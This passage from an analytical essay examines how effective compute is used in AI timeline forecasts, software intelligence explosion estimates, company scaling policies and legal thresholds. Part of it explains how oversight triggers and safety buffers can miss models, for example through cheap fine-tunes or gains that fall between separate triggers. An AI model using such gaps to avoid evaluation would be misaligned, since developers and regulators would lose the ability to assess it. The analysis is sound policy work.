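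The remaining difficulty is locating the target. The 2025 version of the model estimated it by extrapolating time horizons to the length of task that an Automated Coder would need to complete. The forecasters say they don't know what that length is, or whether any finite length would be enough. In 2026 they added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

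Their simplest uplift forecast doesn't use effective compute. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now multiplies programmers' speed by 2, that this uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

This forecast is also sensitive to its inputs. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks are too low. A survey of Anthropic employees gave an average of 4, which the forecasters suspect is too high. Starting from 1.1 instead of 2 lengthens the wait to 38 months, and starting from 4 shortens it to 13. The three methods give similar dates for the Automated Coder, which is mildly reassuring. But the forecasters chose many of the parameters themselves, and they acknowledge that they may have been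 subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### When constant errors cancel

Forecasters can defend the combined total as an index even if none of its multipliers is exactly right. A price index can track inflation without a perfect basket of goods, provided that the basket stays comparable from year to year. Similarly, if a forecaster overstates every OOM by the same factor, k, the distance and the yearly growth are both too large by that factor, and

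T = (k × D) / (k × r) = D / r

where r is the true yearly growth. The error has no effect on the date.

The best argument for adding post-training multipliers to pretraining effective compute, as forecasters do in practice, is that an error in the total can cancel out of the forecast. Suppose that progress over the last four years added up to 6 OOMs, and that the target requires another improvement of the same size. At 1.5 OOMs a year, that will take another four years. Now suppose that post-training, which supplied 0.5 OOMs a year in the forecaster's total, did nothing for the job in question. The real improvement was then 4 OOMs and the real rate is 1 OOM a year, so another improvement of 4 OOMs will still take four years.

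The errors cancel only if the mix of sources stays the same. If compute growth falls to 0.2 OOMs a year and post-training rises to 0.8, the recorded total is still 1.5 and the forecaster still predicts 4 years. But useful growth is now only 0.7 OOMs a year, so the target takes 5.7 years. If developers return to pretraining, with compute at 0.8 and post-training at 0.2, the target takes only 3.1 years. These figures are extremes because they assume post-training is worth nothing, which is unlikely for most jobs. If it is worth half its recorded value, the shift towards post-training increases the time to the target from 4 years to about 4.5.

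The mix of pretraining and post-training has changed since 2024 with the growth of reinforcement learning, and it will change again if Greenblatt is right about pretraining. A capability index such as Epoch AI's suits a changing mix better than a total of inputs, because it measures results regardless of what produced them. It can still be misleading if post-training raises benchmark scores more than it improves performance on real work.

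The defence also doesn't help a forecaster asking what happens if one source of growth slows. Suppose growth in training compute halves, from 0.5 to 0.25 OOMs a year, while other progress continues unchanged. If post-training counts as 0.5 OOMs a year, total growth falls from 1.5 to 1.25 OOMs a year, and the target 60 points away takes 4.8 years. If post-training counts as zero, total growth falls from 1 to 0.75, and the same target takes 5.3 years. The two ways of counting gave the same date before the slowdown, but now their dates differ by six months.

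### The record of Aschenbrenner's forecasts

Two years of results provide some evidence on how well the combined count works. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), written with substantial help from Claude, rates Aschenbrenner's forecast for compute and algorithms as "on track". The scorecard relies on Nathan Delisle's June 2025 check, which treated unhobbling as a third driver worth 0.5 OOMs a year. Individual models were up to about 0.5 OOMs above or below the trend, which is six months in either direction in the worked example.

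Aschenbrenner predicted that models would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026, and the scorecard also rates this prediction as on track. Its evidence includes GPT-5.4's score of about 83% on GDPval, a test of professional knowledge work. As of mid-2026, the scorecard left open his forecast that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), an article reviewing Aschenbrenner's predictions, finds that he was also right about the science benchmark GPQA. Claude 3 Opus scored 60% when he wrote the essays, and he expected models to saturate the benchmark within one or two generations. By May 2026, GPT-5 had scored 88.4% without tools and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 94.3%. He also expected a large jump in capability from letting models think for much longer, and OpenAI released o1 a few months later.

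These successes support Aschenbrenner's judgement about the overall pace more than they support the rule for adding OOMs. With GPT-5, OpenAI probably relied on post-training instead of the larger pretraining run that people would have expected from counting compute. The overall forecast held up because another source of progress made up the difference, as should happen if the total works as an index. But these successes can't show whether reasoning training was worth 0.5, 1 or 2 OOMs, because he never gave unhobbling a testable number.

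*AI 2027*, a more detailed forecast, has been slightly less accurate on timing. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project compared events with its 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress and found that they were moving at roughly 70–90% of the predicted speed. At 75%, progress forecast to take 4 years would take 5.3, a delay of the same order as those caused by many of the errors in the combined count.

### Research returns and a software intelligence explosion

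The split between compute and software matters most in forecasts of what happens once AI can do AI research. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve the software used to train their successors, which then improve it faster, without needing more computing hardware. Whether this happens depends on the returns to research, r:

software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and the feedback loop fades if r is below 1. Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in effort, so any gain they wrongly attribute to research makes their estimate too high.

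Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that several estimates of r are based on software progress of only 3x a year. His own best guess is 10x, which includes post-training and implies a higher r. Suppose, for illustration, that cumulative research effort doubles twice a year. Progress of 3x is 1.6 doublings of efficiency, so r is 0.8 and the feedback loop fades. Progress of 10x is 3.3 doublings, so r is 1.7 and the loop leads to explosive growth.

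Scale dependence lowers r again. If some of the efficiency gain came from applying old improvements to larger training runs, more research alone wouldn't reproduce that part. Suppose training compute, C, grows by 0.5 OOMs a year and part of the software gain grows as C^0.39, like the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Larger runs then account for about 0.65 of the 3.3 doublings, and r falls to 1.3. Ho and colleagues' benchmark data included too few models across a wide enough range of training compute to test for this effect.

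A one-off gain from post-training could matter even more. If reasoning training multiplied efficiency by 10 over two years, it accounted for half of the 3.3 doublings per year. Without it, r is about 0.8. One could object to excluding it, since reasoning training itself came from research and automated researchers might find more techniques like it. But the discovery may also have needed larger models. Ho notes that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, even if someone had thought of it.

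Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he used to think, though he doesn't rule it out. Better data could weaken the bottleneck, for example if AI systems can build better reinforcement learning environments without larger training runs. He puts about a 15% probability on roughly 5 OOMs of software progress in a single year. Greenblatt's median forecast for the first year after AI fully automates AI research is about 6 OOMs.

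The AI Futures Project modelled the problem differently in 2025, using estimates of how quickly AI improves at choosing research directions and experiments. In 38% of its simulations, improvements in that skill alone were enough to make each doubling of research speed take less time than the one before. With the median settings, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

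## Effects on capability thresholds and safety margins

Developers and lawmakers also use compute to decide when a model needs extra tests or safeguards. Many of their rules involve a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards, such as being able to help an amateur build a chemical weapon. A constant error in the combined total can cancel out in a timeline forecast, but not when the total is compared with a threshold, because a rule must be correct for a particular model and often for a particular dangerous ability.

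### Compute, effective compute and measured capability

A rule can set its limit in compute spent, effective compute or measured capability, meaning the model's results on tests of the ability that causes concern. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, then fine-tunes it with another 10²² FLOP to find security flaws in software. The fine-tuning has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 60 on that task and no effect on other tasks.

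Compute spent rises by 0.1%, so a rule based on it would almost certainly not react.

Effective compute rises by a factor of 1 to 60, depending on the benchmark. If the developer averages the gain in orders of magnitude over ten equally weighted domains, and security gains the full factor of 60 while the other nine gain nothing, the overall factor is 60^(1/10), or about 1.5. A rule that requires new tests after a fourfold increase would not be triggered unless security had at least 34% of the weight.

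Measuring capability is the most direct way to see the gain. If ten times the compute quadruples the odds of finding a flaw, the fine-tuning raises the success rate from 5% to about 38%. A rule that limits the success rate to 25% would catch this, provided that somebody runs a security test on the fine-tuned model.

Someone other than a model's original developer may improve it after training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, and they found that fine-tuning sometimes costs less than 0.01% as much, which would be under $5,000. Many people could therefore add a dangerous ability to a model after its developer has finished testing it.

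### Anthropic's separate triggers

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) was a voluntary commitment to strengthen safeguards as its models became more capable. It defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

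The definition thus covered fine-tuning, but fine-tuning also had its own trigger. One likely reason is how Anthropic planned to measure effective compute. Its example was prediction error on a test set, but giving a model a web browser or a scaffold can make it much more useful without changing how well it predicts text. *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* describes how the company used both triggers in practice.

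Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, kept the triggers separate. Under this version, a model needed a comprehensive assessment in either of two cases:

- its effective compute had grown at least fourfold since the last assessment, judging by automated tests in areas relevant to the risks
- six months of fine-tuning, better prompting, scaffolds and similar work had accumulated

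Anthropic measured post-training work in calendar time because it did "not yet have a metric to estimate the impact" of that work. It said that combining pretraining and post-training improvements into one measure was an ongoing area of research.

Separate triggers avoid a doubtful sum, but they can miss combinations of smaller gains, some of which even a rough sum would have caught. Suppose post-training multiplies effective compute by 3 a year. A model with 3 times the effective compute of the last one tested, plus five months of post-training work, sets off neither the fourfold compute trigger nor the six-month trigger. If the gains multiply, its total improvement is 3 × 3^(5/12), or about 4.7 times. The most that could accumulate between assessments is 4 × 3^(1/2), or about 6.9 times, compared with 4 × 3^(1/4), or about 5.3 times, under the earlier three-month interval.

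On average, though, six months would probably have passed before effective compute reached the fourfold trigger. By the same policy's estimates, training compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 2.8, which together multiply effective compute by about 3.4 in six months.

The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* argues that Anthropic should have committed to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months, rather than promising only to check "routinely" whether a model needed one.

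### The factor of 3 in the AI research threshold

Although Anthropic did not add post-training gains to its trigger, it did include them in one of its capability thresholds. The 2024 policy introduced a threshold for AI research, which a model could reach by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling. Anthropic defined this as two years of average progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, within a single year. A footnote gives the average pace:

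4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (algorithms) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35 times a year

Two years at that pace gives a factor of 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept this calculation and both triggers.

The factor of 3 is the informal estimate that some forecasters have borrowed. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic gives no reasoning for it and doubts that Anthropic meant it to be taken seriously. But the factor has a large effect on the threshold because the calculation squares it. Two years of progress would multiply effective compute by about 138 with no post-training factor and by about 3,500 with a factor of 5.

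Including post-training in the threshold wouldn't matter if Anthropic measured new progress the same way, since the post-training factor would appear on both sides of the comparison. However, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining. If pretraining progress doubled in speed, that measure would grow 138-fold in a year, which would look well short of a threshold of 1,000 even though the pace had doubled. To avoid this mistake, Anthropic would have to leave post-training out of the threshold or estimate its current contribution too.

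### What replaced the multipliers

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, has no effective-compute trigger. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also promises a separate discussion whenever it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report. The policy therefore keeps a time-based trigger but replaces the earlier trigger, a fourfold increase in effective compute, with a judgement about capability.

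The third version also kept the compression of two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, but did not state it as a multiple of effective compute. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. An April revision clarified that it means doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities.

A later revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* illustrates the doubling with a normal year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each increase threefold. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup", so a year at twice the normal pace would give something like 81-fold. That is about one-fifteenth of the earlier figure of 1,225, mostly because the example leaves out the post-training factor of 3, which becomes 9 when squared.

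The numbers matter less than they did, because the revised threshold refers to capabilities and Anthropic offers the 81 only as an example. A model can also reach the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of 5. That condition accounts for the model's running cost, which effective compute leaves out.

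OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it dropped the effective compute trigger from its Preparedness Framework. In the December 2023 version, it had promised to run evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. The April 2025 version covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, along with updates and distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. It defines the highest threshold for AI self-improvement in model generations, as a jump like the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time that such progress took in 2024.

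Rules that depend on whether a model is "significantly more capable" can cover a fine-tune that uses little compute but has a large effect, which a compute multiplier might not capture. But outsiders can't easily check whether a company was right to decide that a model didn't meet that standard.

### What legal thresholds count

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI describes company frameworks of this kind as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws still use compute thresholds, but they count operations without adjusting for better methods.

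Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks, among other duties. The Act counts compute from activities meant to improve the model before deployment, and lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. It doesn't list reinforcement learning, but that fits the description too.

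California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, explicitly including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. A distilled model benefits from compute that its developer spent on a different model, which the operation count leaves out, and a rule like this partly corrects for that. New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's.

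The EU's legal count includes the compute used for post-training but not the resulting capability gains. Xiaomi's larger model used about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining and, on the rough estimate given earlier, 7% more for reinforcement learning. The total of about 8.1 × 10²⁴ is below the EU threshold. If reinforcement learning had a CEG of 2.5, the low end of the estimates, the finished model would match a base model trained with 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the coding test. Its effective compute would then be nearly twice the threshold, but its legal count would still be 8.1 × 10²⁴.

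A model can also cross a compute threshold without becoming much more capable. Suppose a company starts with a base model trained on 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, as Cursor did with Composer 2.5, uses 85% of the total compute for additional training. The total is then 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the EU threshold even if the additional training barely improves the model.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The fine-tune for finding security flaws used 0.1%, so it would need more than 300 times as much compute to cross that threshold, however dangerous the resulting model was.

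None of these counts includes the compute a model uses to answer questions after release, so longer reasoning can raise its performance without affecting its legal status.

### How a safety buffer can fail

Because people can improve a model after its developer tests it, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which safeguards begin below the level of capability considered dangerous. Anthropic's first policy had such a buffer. Its tests were supposed to give a warning when a model still needed 6 times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

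Anthropic chose a factor of 6 because it was larger than the fourfold increase in effective compute allowed between tests. If a model fell just short of triggering a warning, its effective compute could quadruple before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. That margin had to cover both training that continued during the tests and new post-training techniques. If post-training gains multiply effective compute by 3 each year, three months of gains amount to a factor of 1.3, which just fits within the margin, but six months amount to 1.7, which exceeds it.

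A yearly average can hide much larger gains in particular domains. Let D be the effective compute at which an unenhanced model becomes dangerous in some domain, and suppose that a developer adds strong safeguards once a model reaches D/6. It releases a model just below that level without them. Someone then adds an enhancement with a multiplier of m, which raises the model's effective compute in that domain to

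(D/6) × m

Suppose the enhancement multiplies effective compute by 60 in one domain, 3.6 in another and 1 in a third. The geometric mean is 6, so the buffer looks well chosen.

| Domain | Multiplier | Level after the enhancement | Effect of a buffer of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding security flaws | 60 | 10 × D | The model passes the dangerous level by a factor of 10 without strong safeguards |
| Planning chemical synthesis | 3.6 | 0.6 × D | The buffer is large enough |
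| Writing persuasive messages | 1 | D/6 | Safeguards start earlier than necessary |

If effective compute grows by an order of magnitude a year, a buffer of 6 brings safeguards forward by about nine months, which has no benefit for persuasive messages. A buffer of 21.5, the arithmetic mean of the multipliers, would still be too small for security flaws. A buffer of 60 would be enough in all three domains but would bring safeguards forward by 1.8 years in each.

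A developer would do better to set a separate buffer for each dangerous domain, based on a high estimate of the gain from post-training in that domain. These buffers could need to be very large even where ability changes little, because a small improvement can equal a large compute multiplier when scores barely rise with compute.

It therefore seems better to express the buffer in test scores. A developer could estimate how many points new techniques might add before the next test, and require safeguards once a model scores within that many points of the dangerous score. This avoids converting points into compute and back, although it still requires a guess about techniques that nobody has invented yet.

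Anthropic found its own buffer hard to apply. It reports in its log that its tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the factor of 6. Anthropic could not confidently predict buffers with its methods, so it relied on observations and rough predictions. The 2024 policy dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic instead promised to test models with the kinds of fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompts that a realistic attacker might use, and to informally forecast how much results would improve before the next round of tests.

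According to the log, some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and choosing the best of several answers. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, both techniques had gains of more than 6 on some tests. If the gains on dangerous tasks were similar, omitting either technique could have used up the whole buffer.

Anthropic nevertheless thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low. In a reply to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team clarified that the tests had missed a significant amount of capability, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better techniques were unlikely to push them over.

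That was a reasonable defence for the models of 2024, but it gets weaker as models approach a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### The case for compute triggers

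Compute thresholds still have the practical advantage that developers can apply them before training begins. They know roughly how large the model will be and how much data it will use, so they can estimate the FLOP in advance. Under the EU AI Act, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it.

Measuring capability takes much longer than measuring compute. Anthropic's 2024 policy allows about a month for a comprehensive assessment and the decision that follows. Anthropic moved from testing every three months to every six, partly because frequent testing left its teams too little time to improve their methods. A compute threshold helps identify which models deserve this effort. It can also flag a model with dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for, since larger training runs tend to improve many abilities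 at once.

In principle, effective compute would be a better basis for a legal threshold than a count of operations, because a fixed number of operations yields more capability every year. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, as Epoch AI estimated for pretraining, a model trained with the same number of operations three years later has about 22 times the effective compute. But the estimate ranges from 1.8 to 5.3 a year, so the factor after three years could be anywhere from about 6 to 150. A developer and a regulator using the same study could therefore differ by a factor of 25 in their estimates of a model's effective compute, and disagree about whether it was over the limit. It is easier to count operations and revise the limit periodically, which the EU AI Act allows the Commission to do in response to algorithmic improvements.

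A simple trigger also makes sense if its only effect is to require an evaluation, because a false alarm wastes some testing, whereas a missed model could be dangerous. Compute thresholds will miss enhancements that use little compute, so they need to be combined with other triggers, such as a regular date for repeat tests or a new technique aimed at a dangerous domain. The EU AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, using criteria that include benchmark results. Any of these could prompt a new security test of the model fine-tuned to find security flaws. The developer could then choose safeguards based on the model's 38% success rate, without settling whether the fine-tuning was worth 1.5 or 60 times the compute.
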